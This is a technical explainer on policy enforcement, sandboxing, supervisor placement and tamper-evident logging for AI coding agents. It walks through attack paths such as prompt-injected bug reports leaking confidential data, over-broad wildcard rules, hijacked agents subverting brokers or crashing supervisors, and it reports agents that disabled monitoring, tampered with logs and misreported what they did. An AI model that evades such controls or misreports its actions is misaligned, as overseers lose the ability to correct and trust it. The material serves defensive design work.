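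A policy is a function that takes a description of a request and returns a decision:

*decision = policy(who, action, resource, context)*

"Who" identifies the agent and, if possible, the employee it is working for. The action is an operation, such as a push, and the resource is what it affects, such as a branch. The context holds other relevant facts, such as which files the push changes. The decision is to allow the request, deny it or ask a person.

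### Deciding and enforcing

NIST's division between a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point also works for files, tools and shell commands. Abdollahi and colleagues use it for file access in Airlock, where a policy engine decides whether to allow each request and a separate file server enforces the decision. This division lets a company keep one set of rules for many enforcement points and change those rules without touching the code that handles hostile input.

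Under this division, the enforcement point must describe each request correctly and then carry out exactly what it described. If a command pushes to two branches and the enforcement point reports only one, the decision point's answer may be correct for that push but wrong for the whole command. The enforcement point also needs a rule for what to do when it gets no answer. Refusing the request is safer, but an outage of the decision point then stops every agent.

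### A policy for the coding agent

Suppose an employee asks the agent to fix a failing test in the repository acme/shop. A readable policy for this task could be:

- Allow the coding agent to read acme/shop.
- Allow it to push to the branch agent/fix-cart-test and open a pull request from there.
- Ask the employee if a push changes a build workflow.
- Never allow it to merge.
- Deny anything that no rule allows.

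When several rules match, a denial takes priority over a question, and a question over a permission. Three requests then produce three different results:

| Request | Rules that match | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Push a change to cart.py to agent/fix-cart-test | Pushes to this branch | Allow |
| Push a change to the release workflow to the same branch | Pushes to this branch; changes to build workflows | Ask |
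| Merge the pull request | No merging | Deny |

No other rule permits a merge, so the rule against merging becomes useful only when somebody later adds a broad permission, such as full access to acme/shop. Docker's *Organization policies* describes the same two principles for its sandboxes: a matching denial overrides any permission, and anything without a permission fails. A central security team can therefore write a few denials that no other team can override.

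Each readable rule corresponds to several technical requests. On GitHub, an agent can merge a pull request through the web API, combine two branches with a different API call, use the GraphQL interface, or push the changes to the main branch. A policy that blocks only the usual merge call leaves the other routes open. Denying requests by default blocks them too, unless a permission is broad enough to include them.

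The rule about branches is harder to enforce from the network. Git sends the branch name in the body of a request, so pushes to the agent's branch and the main branch have the same method and path. The company can protect the main branch at the repository service, or give the agent a tool that pushes only to the permitted branch.

### How OpenShell checks a request

NVIDIA launched OpenShell in March 2026 as an open-source runtime for existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Users deal with its gateway, which creates sandboxes and distributes policies and credentials. Each sandbox has its own supervisor, which runs outside it. Inside the sandbox, a small unprivileged process called the broker starts the agent and watches its connections. A request from the agent goes through these steps:

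1. A program in the sandbox tries to open a connection. The broker intercepts the system call and forwards it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor looks up the destination and the program that is calling. Both must appear in the same block of the policy, or the connection fails.
3. If the policy requires inspection, the supervisor decrypts the traffic and checks the method and path of every request.
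4. Optional filters examine the body of the request. A built-in example removes text that looks like a common type of API key.
5. The supervisor inserts the real credential and sends the request.

The broker runs in the same sandbox as the agent, so a hijacked agent may be able to take over the broker. Abdollahi and colleagues explain that OpenShell therefore also removes every network path from the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor. An agent that defeats the broker can send the supervisor false requests, but it cannot reach the internet directly.

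NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* shows how these rules separate reading from writing on one API. For the coding agent, the company could let GitHub's command-line program send GET requests under /repos/acme/shop and POST requests to create pull requests there. The program could then list pull requests, but its PUT request to merge one would fail, even though both requests use the same server and token.

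Small details of the rule language affect what a policy permits. In OpenShell, an asterisk in a path can match several segments, including the slashes between them. NVIDIA's example rule for creating issues, "/repos/*/issues", therefore covers every owner and repository. An agent with this permission and a token with broad access could post stolen text to a repository the attacker can read. Naming the owner and repository in the rule prevents this.

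Combining rules can also grant access that nobody intended. An OpenShell block lets every program it lists reach every destination it lists. If a block lets a package installer reach a registry, and an administrator adds Git and the repository service to that block, the installer can also reach the repository service. OpenShell's gateway rejects such an update unless the update explicitly names every resulting pair of program and destination.

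When administrators change the network rules of a running sandbox, the supervisor closes connections that it opened under the old rules, so a program cannot keep using an old permission by staying connected. If the supervisor receives an invalid policy, it blocks all new outgoing traffic by default. Operators who prioritize availability can keep the last valid policy in force instead.

The file rules can fail less safely. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's "best effort" mode prints a warning and continues without Landlock's file restrictions if the host's kernel doesn't support them. A company that depends on those restrictions should choose the stricter setting, which prevents the sandbox from starting without them.

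### Proving that permissions stay within a boundary

*Harden Sandbox Policy* describes an early OpenShell prototype that shows why reading a policy line by line is not enough. The example policy is meant to give an agent read-only access to GitHub by blocking POST, PUT and DELETE requests to the API. It also lets Git connect to github.com without inspection. Git uses its own protocol inside the encrypted connection, so the API restrictions don't apply to it. The agent's token permits writing, so its push succeeds even though every component works as designed.

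To find such combinations, the prototype translated three inputs into logical formulas: the policy, the permissions of each token, and a list of what each program can do. It then used Z3, an SMT solver, to search for a write that the whole system would allow. An SMT solver either finds values that make a set of formulas true or proves that none exist. Any write it found was a concrete attack path, and a proof that none existed meant the policy was read-only, to the extent that the formulas described the system accurately. A company could also record paths it had decided to accept, such as the one to its model provider.

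NVIDIA later replaced this prototype with a prover that compares two policies. NVIDIA (2026) describes the larger one as a ceiling that the organization sets. A ticket by zredlined, in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks*, sets out the aim: no local user, agent, reviewer or policy update should be able to exceed the maximum. The solver looks for an action *x* that satisfies

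*Candidate(x) and not Maximum(x)*

where each formula is true if that policy permits *x*. Suppose the maximum permits only GET requests under /repos/acme, and an agent proposes GET and POST under /repos/acme/shop. The solver can return a POST request to /repos/acme/shop/issues as its counterexample. If the proposal contains only GET, no counterexample exists, and the proof covers every possible path, which testing could never do.

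According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the current prover also includes access that a sandbox gains from the services attached to it. Amazon engineers had already applied the same general method to cloud permissions in 2018. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes their tool, Zelkova, which compares access policies and finds mistakes in them.

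A proof covers only what the formulas represent. NVIDIA's *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (2026), a draft from June, did not yet model denials, query parameters, GraphQL or tool rules. If a prover ignores a denial in the proposed policy, it overestimates what the proposal permits and can raise a false alarm. If it ignores a denial in the maximum policy, it overestimates what the maximum allows and may pass an excessive proposal. A prover can avoid the second error by rejecting any policy with features it cannot represent.

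A proposal can also be too broad even if it stays below the ceiling. In zredlined's example, an agent is refused one exact request and then asks for access to every path. The ticket describes narrowness as a separate question and such a proposal as unsuitable for automatic approval.

### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

OpenShell's policy format is specific to its sandboxes. Cedar and Open Policy Agent are general-purpose systems that companies already use for other kinds of access control.

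Cedar is an open-source policy language that Amazon developed. Part of the example policy looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"coding",
  action == Action::"push",
  resource == Branch::"acme/shop/agent/fix-cart-test"
);
forbid (principal, action == Action::"merge", resource);
```

Cedar denies by default, and any matching "forbid" overrides every "permit". The language has no loops, which makes it practical to translate policies into a form a solver can analyze. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so an application that needs a person's approval has to get that approval itself and then resubmit the request with the approval in the context.

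Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents, uses Cedar at the gateway through which agents call their tools. Each tool is an action, and a rule can test the tool's arguments, so a company could, for example, permit refunds below $500. AWS also offers to translate rules from ordinary English into Cedar. The check covers only calls that go through the gateway, so a shell with its own network connection needs separate restrictions.

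Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a policy engine that takes and returns structured data. Its language, Rego, can express almost any rule and return any answer, so a policy can return "ask" directly, along with a reason and the name of the person to contact. This flexibility makes Rego policies harder to analyze than Cedar's. OPA does not enforce its decisions, so each product has to supply its own enforcement point, as Omega does for its agents' tool calls.

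Cedar is the better choice for a company that wants proofs about simple permissions. OPA fits better where decisions depend on many kinds of data or where engineers already use it elsewhere. The choice matters less than how well the enforcement point describes each action to the engine. For example, neither engine can refuse a push to the main branch if the enforcement point never reports the branch name.

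### Rules on tools and their arguments

Several research groups have built policy systems specifically for agents. The most common test of these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some tool results contain an attacker's instructions.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the arguments of every tool call against a set of rules. For example, a rule can let a banking agent transfer money only to recipients the user has paid before. If a call breaks a rule, the agent gets an error message and can try something else. With these rules, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from about 40 percent to a few percent or less, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. A model can also write the rules from the user's request and revise them as the task proceeds. Revising them is riskier than writing them, because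 by then the agent has read text from outside.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and a response. For the coding agent, a rule could trigger on a shell command, check whether the command deletes files outside the project and, if it does, ask the employee about it. In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe runs by code agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. Each check added only milliseconds. The tests covered dangerous requests and mistakes, so the results are not comparable with AgentDojo's.

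AgentBound (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, *Securing AI Agent Execution*, 2025) restricts the servers that supply tools instead of the agent that calls them. It borrows the idea from Android, where an app declares which permissions it needs. A weather server, for example, can declare that it needs access to one web address and no files, and AgentBound runs it in a container with only that access. It blocked most attacks from a set of malicious servers and added negligible delay. A malicious server can still misuse the access it legitimately needs, or return text that misleads the agent.

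### A leak that separate checks miss

Suppose the coding agent may read all of acme/shop, including a file of confidential supplier prices, and may comment on the company's public issue tracker. An attacker files a bug report there, asking for the contents of the price file "to reproduce the problem". The agent reads the file and posts the prices in a comment. A policy applied to each action separately allows both, because both are ordinary parts of the agent's work. Searching the comment for text from the file would catch an exact copy, but could miss the prices if the agent translated or summarized them.

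Information flow control handles this by attaching labels to data. One label records who may read a piece of data, and another records whether it came from a trusted source. When a program combines two pieces, the result keeps the stricter of each:

*readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)*

| Step | Who may read the data | Trusted source? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Anyone | No | Allow |
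| Read the price file | Employees | Yes | Allow |
| Write a comment from both | Employees | No | Allow |
| Post the comment publicly | Employees | No | Deny, because anyone could read it |

The check also works on translated or summarized data, because the label depends on where the data came from, not on its wording.

This method is harder to apply to language models because nobody can tell which parts of a prompt influenced the output. A safe system therefore has to give the output the strictest labels of anything in the prompt. After reading one confidential file, an agent could no longer post anything in public, even a harmless message such as "fixed".

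*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that avoids this by keeping outside data away from the model that plans. That model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A separate interpreter runs the program, labels every value and checks a policy before each call. To extract something from outside text, such as an email address, the program sends the text to a second model that has no tools. An attacker's text can change the address this model returns, but it cannot add a step to the program.

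CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantee covers the program's actions and the flow of data between them. An attacker can still make a summary of an email false, because the user asked for a summary. Information can also leak through the program's behavior. If the program posts one of two harmless comments depending on a secret, a reader learns one bit of the secret.

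*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop. Fides stores a tool's result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, so the model's own labels stay unchanged. If the model needs a fact from the contents, a second model can extract it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. Fides completed a broad range of AgentDojo's tasks while enforcing its labels, and its checks do not depend on a model recognizing an attack.

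Both designs suit tasks where the user's request largely determines the steps, such as finding an invoice and paying it. A coding agent has to read an error message before it knows which file to open next, so outside text necessarily influences its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) addresses a similar problem for agents that operate a graphical screen. Its planner writes out all the branches of a task before the agent looks at the screen. The agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of the best unprotected models. This design also allows a new attack, in which someone changes what the screen shows so that the agent takes a legitimate but unwanted branch.

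For coding agents today, it is simpler and more practical for the company to track labels for the whole session than for each value. Once the agent has read a confidential file, it loses permission to write anywhere public until a new session begins. This blocks some legitimate comments, but it stops the leak of the price file and requires no change to how the agent plans.

### Who writes the policy

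Every result so far depends on somebody having written a suitable policy. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly assume that the user will select the right one. But an employee who wants a test fixed will rarely know which domains, paths and programs the fix requires.

A model can write the first draft of a policy. In AgentSpec's tests with household robots, about 96 percent of the actions flagged by rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71 percent of the dangerous actions. For code, o1's rules identified 87 percent of the risky examples. AgentBound generated permissions from the source code of 296 popular tool servers with about 81 percent accuracy. Current models would probably do better. Even so, an unnecessary permission causes no error, so it can stay in the policy for years. A generator that reads a server's code may also grant a malicious server the access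 its attack requires.

OpenShell can let the agent help to write its own policy. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a feature, off by default, that works as follows:

1. The supervisor refuses a request and returns the program, host, method and path that had no matching rule.
2. The agent drafts a rule, ideally for one method and the smallest useful path, and submits it with an explanation.
3. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the rule.
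4. If the developer approves it, the supervisor loads the new rule and the agent can retry. If not, the agent receives the developer's reason and can submit a narrower rule.

The developer approves the structured rule, and the agent's explanation has no effect on what the rule permits. This matters because a hijacked agent can write a convincing explanation for a harmful rule. The rejection reasons help honest agents, but a hijacked agent can also use them to revise its next attempt.

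NVIDIA tested this process against agents trying to get write access to a protected GitHub repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions over ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. It wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access, but OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The test supports using a fixed check to back up a reviewer that can be fooled. However, it covers only one clearly defined goal, and the hardest proposals to judge are valid rules that are slightly too broad.

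### Differences between the check and the action

A policy engine checks a description of an action, so an attacker can look for cases where the action differs from its description. Git's uninspected connection is one such case. Shell commands create many more, because a command can contain other commands, expand variables or run a script. If a person approves running test.sh and the agent changes the file before it runs, the agent runs code that the person did not approve. Running a copy of the approved file that the agent cannot change prevents this.

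OpenShell guards against several such mismatches. Its supervisor refuses a request whose header names a different host from the one it approved for the connection. If an agent sends several MCP calls in one batch and any of them is forbidden, the whole batch fails. The gateway also refuses updates that put an MCP server on the same host and port as an ordinary web API if the two are inspected differently, because a general rule for web requests could then let through a tool call that the MCP rules deny.

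Rules that name a program also have a weakness when that program is an interpreter. Permission for Git to contact a server is fairly specific, but permission for Python covers any Python script the agent writes. Naming the program still helps against accidental connections and simple malware, but protection against a hijacked agent with an interpreter comes from the restrictions on destinations, methods and paths.

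### Permitted actions with harmful meaning

Trend Micro, a security company, criticizes OpenShell for passing permitted messages between agents without checking what the messages mean. If an agent is allowed to contact a billing server, OpenShell does not check whether the agent's instructions came from a poisoned tool description. NVIDIA's documentation now describes rules for individual MCP tools, so a company can let an agent read a bill but not issue a refund. However, OpenShell does not inspect what MCP servers send back. It also cannot yet check a tool's arguments, so an agent with permission to issue refunds can issue one of any size to anyone, unless the billing server sets its own limit.

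Rules on arguments, like those of Progent and AgentCore, can limit the amount and the recipient. They help most when harm depends on a number or a name, and least when it depends on the meaning of free text. The coding agent's pull request is mostly code, which is a form of free text, so the company still needs tests and a reviewer who reads the change.

### Approval out of habit

People can judge meaning, so asking them to approve actions can help with these problems. But each request interrupts somebody, and most requests are harmless. After approving 50 harmless requests in a row, people tend to approve the next without reading it. NVIDIA compares running an agent that needs constant approval to babysitting. The AI reviewer in its test made about 46 decisions per hour of session time, more than an employee could make carefully alongside other work.

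Even a careful reviewer will probably approve a harmful request eventually if an agent can keep asking. Limiting repeated proposals and pausing an agent after several refusals therefore make approval safer.

The most effective remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts in its internal use of Claude Code by 84 percent, because actions that stay inside the sandbox need no approval. The remaining prompts should be for actions that are both rare and hard to reverse. In the example policy, the employee has to respond only when a push changes a build workflow.

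Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, where users can approve or reject requests for more permissions. This gets answers quickly, but busy users may approve requests without thinking. A better request would state the exact change in permissions, how long it would last and the worst the agent could do with it. It would also keep the agent's own explanation separate. If nobody answers, the request should expire without granting anything.

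## Where the enforcement and the audit log run

Policy engines and approval prompts are ordinary programs, so a hijacked agent that can change them can remove its own limits. The rule against merging no longer restricts the coding agent if the agent can edit the rule, stop the program that enforces it or take over the machine it runs on. Abdollahi and colleagues state the general principle that a supervisor's controls are only as strong as its isolation from the agent.

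The audit log needs the same separation from the agent. If the agent merges its own code and then deletes the log entry, the company has to find out about the merge some other way and cannot tell what else happened. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits of recent escapes found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. NVIDIA (2026) notes that some agents also misreported what they had done, so an agent's own account cannot replace a log that is out of its reach.

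### Five places to run the supervisor

| Where the supervisor runs | What an attacker must compromise | Can the host's administrator switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | The harness's process or its settings files | Yes |
| In another process or container | The shared kernel | Yes |
| On the host, outside a microVM | The virtual machine monitor, KVM, or a host program that reads the guest's messages | Yes |
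| In a separate confidential VM | The software in that VM, or the processor's security firmware or hardware | Yes, but this also cuts off the agent |
| On a separate network processor | That processor's software, unless another network path avoids it | Not from the host, according to NVIDIA |

A check inside the harness is the easiest to build and has the most information, because it receives the whole tool call, such as a request to merge pull request 12, and the conversation that led to it. But the agent's shell often runs under the same user account as the harness, so a single command can remove the check.

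If the supervisor runs in a separate container from the agent, the kernel isolates them from each other, and an attacker needs a kernel flaw or a configuration mistake, such as an exposed Docker socket, to reach the supervisor. OpenShell does this by default. The separation has little effect on performance. When Abdollahi and colleagues moved two communicating programs into separate containers, throughput stayed within 13 percent of its previous level.

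An attacker who controls the guest kernel in a microVM still has to break out to reach the host. The company loses this advantage if it puts its monitoring software inside the guest. Ghosh points out that code running with full privileges next to a monitor can kill it, starve it of processor time or give it false information. A supervisor on the host avoids this, but it can observe only actions that cross the VM boundary. It also has to decrypt the agent's traffic to distinguish a merge from a comment, which a check in the harness can do without decryption.

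The first three placements all depend on the host. An escaped agent or outside intruder that takes over the host's kernel also controls the supervisor. Putting the supervisor in its own confidential VM or on a network processor removes that dependence. Omega's supervisor shares a confidential VM with its agents, so its policy enforcement depends on the privilege levels that separate them.

None of these placements helps if an attacker can log in as the administrator and change the policy. The account that edits the policy therefore needs at least as much protection as the program that enforces it. For a company that trusts its own servers, a sensible minimum is to run the agent in a microVM and the supervisor outside it on the host. The supervisor then keeps working even if the agent's operating system is fully compromised, and the setup needs no hardware beyond ordinary virtualization support.

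### Tracekit Box

Ghosh's sandbox, Tracekit Box, released in October 2026, is a complete example of this placement. Its microVMs have no network card, so their only way out is vsock, where a daemon on the host serves three ports. The first carries commands into the guest, the second carries the guest's web requests to the proxy, and the third delivers the startup settings once and then closes.

A separate program called the signer makes the policy decisions and holds the key that signs the records. It listens on a local socket on the host, which the guest has no way to reach. If an operator tells the guest to install a Python library, the process is as follows:

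1. The daemon sends the signer the exact command, its working directory, its environment variables and any input it already has.
2. The signer checks its policy and signs a decision. If it refuses, the command never starts.
3. The guest runs the command, and the package installer asks the proxy for a connection to the registry.
4. The proxy checks the address and asks the signer for a second decision before it connects.
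5. When the command ends, the daemon reports the exit status, and the signer adds it to the record.

The signer also makes the policy decisions on the files in the agent's patch. It signs some other events without deciding on them, such as each use of a secret. Some of these events come from the host, while others rely on data the guest sent. The record labels those that rely on guest data as untrusted, so that a reviewer knows which entries a hostile agent could have influenced.

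A signed decision is useful only if it describes what runs. Tracekit Box quotes each command so that a shell would read the same program name as the signer does, and it refuses environment variables such as PATH that could silently substitute another program. Testing still found a mismatch, because some shells treat a name that begins with a percent sign as a reference to a background job. The signed line could therefore have named something other than the program that ran.

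#### Tests of the system

Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks on real virtualization hardware, and all passed in 28.5 seconds. One confirmed that the guest had no network interface except the internal one that programs use to communicate with each other. In another, the signer refused a command that would have killed it. The last check applied the agent's changes, exported the signed record and verified it. Each check covers one representative case, so they show that the parts work together but provide little evidence about unusual attacks.

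For those, Ghosh wrote 15 fuzz targets, which feed a component huge numbers of strange inputs and test whether a stated property still holds. One such property is that no response passed to the guest contains a real secret. Fuzzing produced nine findings, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh has fixed them all. In one, the proxy passed on responses with invalid status codes (below 100) without removing secrets, so a service that repeated the request in its response could have given the agent the real token.

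The project contains about 25,600 lines of code, most of which runs on the host. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines in 2020. A supervisor of this kind therefore adds considerably to the trusted computing base. Its proxy has to interpret whatever the guest sends, which makes it a more promising target for attackers than the small set of virtual devices.

#### Who could forge a record

In every run that Ghosh reports, the signer used the same user account as the daemon. The agent could not reach the signing key from inside the microVM, but any other program running under that account could have signed a false record. If the signer had its own account, only that account and the host's administrator could do so. A witness on another machine, periodically countersigning the log, would also reveal any later rewriting. When the system runs inside an automated GitHub job, the job could forge the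 record.

Sharing an account also weakens enforcement. The daemon accepts commands from any program running as the same user, so an orchestrator (a program that starts and directs agents) that can run shell commands as that user can approve its own network connections. Ghosh tells operators to run the orchestrator under a different account.

The first version also runs Firecracker without the jailer, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine monitor can do anything the daemon's user can, except make the system calls that Firecracker's own filter blocks. It supports only one host. Ghosh has not measured how much the signed decisions slow an agent down, or asked a capable agent to try to escape.

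### Failing closed

Any supervisor outside the agent can crash or lose contact. A system fails open if the agent then continues without checks, and it fails closed if the agent has to stop. Failing open would give an attacker a simple plan, which is to crash the supervisor first and attack afterwards. Tracekit Box fails closed:

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| No signer is running at startup | The daemon does not start |
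| The signer stops answering | The daemon refuses every new command, connection and file write |
| An important record cannot enter the queue, or the signer refuses it | The daemon stops the microVM and records how many entries it lost |
| The daemon crashes | Nobody can apply the job's patch or export its record |

When the daemon cannot record an action, it stops the job and counts the loss, which at least makes the gap visible. Otherwise, a reader of the log could not tell an action that never happened from one that nobody recorded. If the daemon cannot record an exit status, however, it counts the loss but lets the job continue.

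Failing closed lets an agent cause an outage, intentionally or by accident. A program that retries a forbidden address thousands of times could fill the queue and stop its own job. Tracekit Box prevents this by recording at most 20 of its own refusals per second and logging only a total for the rest. Operators can also start the daemon without a signer, which triggers a warning, but a daemon that keeps records will not apply patches from a job run this way.

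If an agent starts to look suspicious, the signer can order the daemon to pause or kill its microVM. The daemon polls for these orders every two seconds during the first minute and every 15 seconds after that, which is fast enough to limit a prolonged data theft but far too slow to prevent the theft of a token. The per-request decisions matter more because they are made before the action happens.

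### Airlock

Tracekit Box has to trust its host completely. Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues described in November 2026, assumes that the agent and the host may both be hostile and may cooperate. It runs the agent in one Arm CCA confidential VM and OpenShell's supervisor in another.

When the two VMs start, each gives the processor's security firmware a policy that names the other by its launch measurement. If the policies agree and the measurements match, the firmware opens a region of memory that only these two VMs can access. It also removes any memory that the agent's VM shared with the host. Neither VM can change its policy afterwards. When a test then opens a source file, the request travels like this:

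1. The kernel in the agent's VM writes the request into the shared memory.
2. The firmware sends an interrupt directly to the supervisor's VM, without passing control to the host.
3. A file server in the supervisor's VM finds the file, refuses any link that leads outside the permitted directory, and asks a policy engine for a decision.
4. If the policy engine allows the request, the file server reads the file from its own disk and puts the contents in the shared memory.

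Network requests use the same memory, and the supervisor opens the real connection through its own VM's network card. Even the agent's operating system files come through the file server, so an agent that gains full control of its own kernel still has no disk or network card that bypasses the policy. Airlock also gives the file rules to Landlock inside the sandbox, but the outer check covers every process in the agent's VM, including those that set up the sandbox.

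The supervisor opens the connection to the agent's VM and accepts none from it, which prevents a hijacked agent from posing as a new trusted component. The agent's remaining way in is to send hostile requests. The file server, the policy engine, the supervisor and the firmware (to which the researchers added 629 lines) must all process these correctly. An attacker who finds a usable flaw in any of them, or in the processor, may be able to escape the policy.

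Airlock reduces covert channels to the host but does not remove them. The agent's VM still passes control to the host when it reads certain emulated device settings, and a cooperating host could read data from the values or timing of those accesses. On current Arm designs, the host can also see that a signal between the two VMs is in progress. The researchers expect a newer interrupt controller to hide this.

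#### The cost of a second VM

Abdollahi and colleagues could not buy a processor with Arm CCA, so they measured speed on a development board that emulates CCA in software. The results estimate performance on future hardware but do not show how well that hardware would resist an attack.

The researchers chose 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark for personal agents, with four each for disk, memory and network work. The OpenClaw agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, performed each task six times per configuration. In the baseline configuration, the agent and its supervisor shared one confidential VM.

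| Measure | Shared VM | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local system time per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Total time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Total time with external logging | Not measured | 95.0 s | +11% over the shared VM without logging |
| Socket throughput | Baseline | 4.1 to 13.5 Gbit/s | −51% to −70% |

Total time rose much less than local time because the agent spent over 70 percent of each task waiting for the model. The 7 percent figure is also uncertain because the number of steps the model takes varies between runs. Disk tasks finished 4 percent faster with Airlock because the model happened to take fewer steps, even though Airlock only adds work. Local time per step, which avoids most of this variation, rose by 28 percent.

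The loss of socket throughput mainly affects large transfers. Very short messages made the round trip in 12 percent less time than in the baseline. Among file operations, small writes that must reach the disk immediately slowed down the most, with 2.5 times the delay. This would slow a coding agent whose tests use a database more than one that mostly reads and edits source files.

These figures measure only the overhead of separating the supervisor from the agent. The baseline already ran in a confidential VM, so a company moving from an ordinary virtual machine would also have the overhead of memory encryption. However, the researchers expect proper CCA hardware to handle network and disk interrupts more efficiently than their board. They did not check whether the agent completed the tasks correctly.

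### Hash chains and external ledgers

A tamper-evident log does not prevent changes, but it makes them detectable. It relies on a hash function, *H*, such as SHA-256. Suppose the supervisor writes three records about the coding agent:

- *r₁*: it read the file of supplier prices.
- *r₂*: it connected to an unfamiliar upload site.
- *r₃*: it opened a pull request.

The supervisor computes a hash for each record that also covers the previous hash:

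*h₁ = H(r₁)*

*h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)*

*h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)*

If an intruder changes *r₂* to record that the agent connected to the package registry, anyone who recomputes the chain gets a different *h₂*, and therefore a different *h₃*. Deleting *r₂* has the same effect. However, an intruder who controls the whole log can recompute *h₂* and *h₃* so that the false chain is consistent. Deleting *r₃* is even easier, because the first two records still form a valid chain.

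Both tricks fail if somebody else already has a copy of *h₃*. Airlock sends its hashes to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. By default, Airlock collects records for two seconds, then sends one entry with the latest hash and as many of the records as fit in 8 KiB. Some of the evidence therefore survives even if an intruder erases the local log. If nothing happens for ten seconds, Airlock adds a record of the inactivity so that an investigator can distinguish an idle agent from a broken logger.

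Checking a single record in a long chain is slow, so many logs also use a Merkle tree, which hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains. Proving that a record belongs to the tree takes one hash per level. Ghosh's demonstration job produced 102 records in a tree of 5,978 entries, where a proof needs at most 13 hashes.

#### Recording before acting

Airlock can record an action before or after it takes effect. It opens a new HTTPS connection only after the external ledger has confirmed the record, because nobody can retrieve data once it has been sent. The wait adds an average of 259 milliseconds per connection, most of which is the ledger's response time. Each task opened an average of 14.6 such connections, which added about 3.8 seconds per task.

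File accesses do not wait for their log records to be saved. Logging them took less than a tenth of a second per task, even though one task made 236,000 file requests. Making every request wait would have made the system too slow to use. As a result, an intruder who takes over the supervisor's VM can erase the last few seconds of records of file accesses, DNS lookups and unencrypted web requests, but not the record of an HTTPS connection that has already opened.

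Waiting for the ledger also means that the agent cannot open a new connection to its model if the ledger goes down. A company could reduce the delay and this risk by keeping connections open longer, but each record would then cover more requests and show less precisely when the agent sent something.

### What a valid log does not prove

The log records which service an agent contacted but usually not what it sent. If a hijacked agent uploads the company's code to an attacker's account on the repository service, the log entry looks the same as one for an ordinary push. Recording every request in full would help an investigator, but it would also fill the log with sensitive data that an attacker could steal.

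A valid log may also be incomplete. Tracekit Box records a command the operator starts, but if that command is a script that runs a hundred more, the record contains only one decision and whatever crossed the microVM's boundary. Its record of connections is complete only because the microVM has no other exit. The record doesn't prove this, so the reader has to trust that the job ran in such a microVM.

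Hashes can show that a record has not changed since it was written, but not that it was true at the time. Airlock partly addresses this by starting each chain with an attestation report that identifies the logger's signing certificate and the current boot of its VM, so a verifier can confirm which software wrote the entries. If an attacker later takes over that VM, new entries may be false but will still carry valid signatures, which do not reveal when the takeover happened.

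A true and complete record can still contain harmful actions. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could use the evidence to confirm that a request comes from an agent confined by a known policy. The website's operator would then know what the agent could reach, but not whether the customer wanted the booking.

Protecting a log's contents can make the log less useful. Tracekit Box keeps private information out of its exported record by replacing the details of observed events with keyed hashes. An outside investigator can verify that an event occurred at a certain point in the job, but needs the company's help to learn what the event was.

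### NVIDIA Sentry

In September 2026, NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with a hardware design called Sentry. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes Sentry as a watchdog that runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network device with its own processor and software, separate from the server's main processor. In NVIDIA's design, the agents and OpenShell run on the main processor, and the BlueField-4 sits on the path between each agent and its model.

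NVIDIA observes that conventional security software runs on the system it protects, so an intruder who takes over the host can disable it. Software on the DPU keeps running. This placement also protects a company that owns its servers and trusts their operator, because an agent that escapes to the host still has to send its traffic through the DPU.

According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry gets its information mainly from DOCA Tower, a proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against Open Policy Agent rules, and DOCA Argus, which reads the host's memory. NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* says that Argus examines selected parts of memory and extracts information only from kernel structures. A policy can combine the two sources to require that a request come from a container with an approved hash. Sentry can also use AI models to classify the agent's communications.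 It keeps its records on the DPU.

Sentry can stop an agent from choosing its next action by blocking its access to the model, but this does not stop a script that the agent has already started. To contain that script, Sentry must also block the machine's other network traffic, and the server must have no second network card that bypasses the DPU.

#### NVIDIA's claims and the published measurements

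NVIDIA claims that Sentry quarantines an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) repeats that claim and adds another, that Sentry can increase agent capacity by up to 20 percent. The article attributes both to NVIDIA and cites no test results. Each of the headline numbers leaves out something a buyer would need:

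| NVIDIA's claim | What a buyer would still need to measure |
|---|---|
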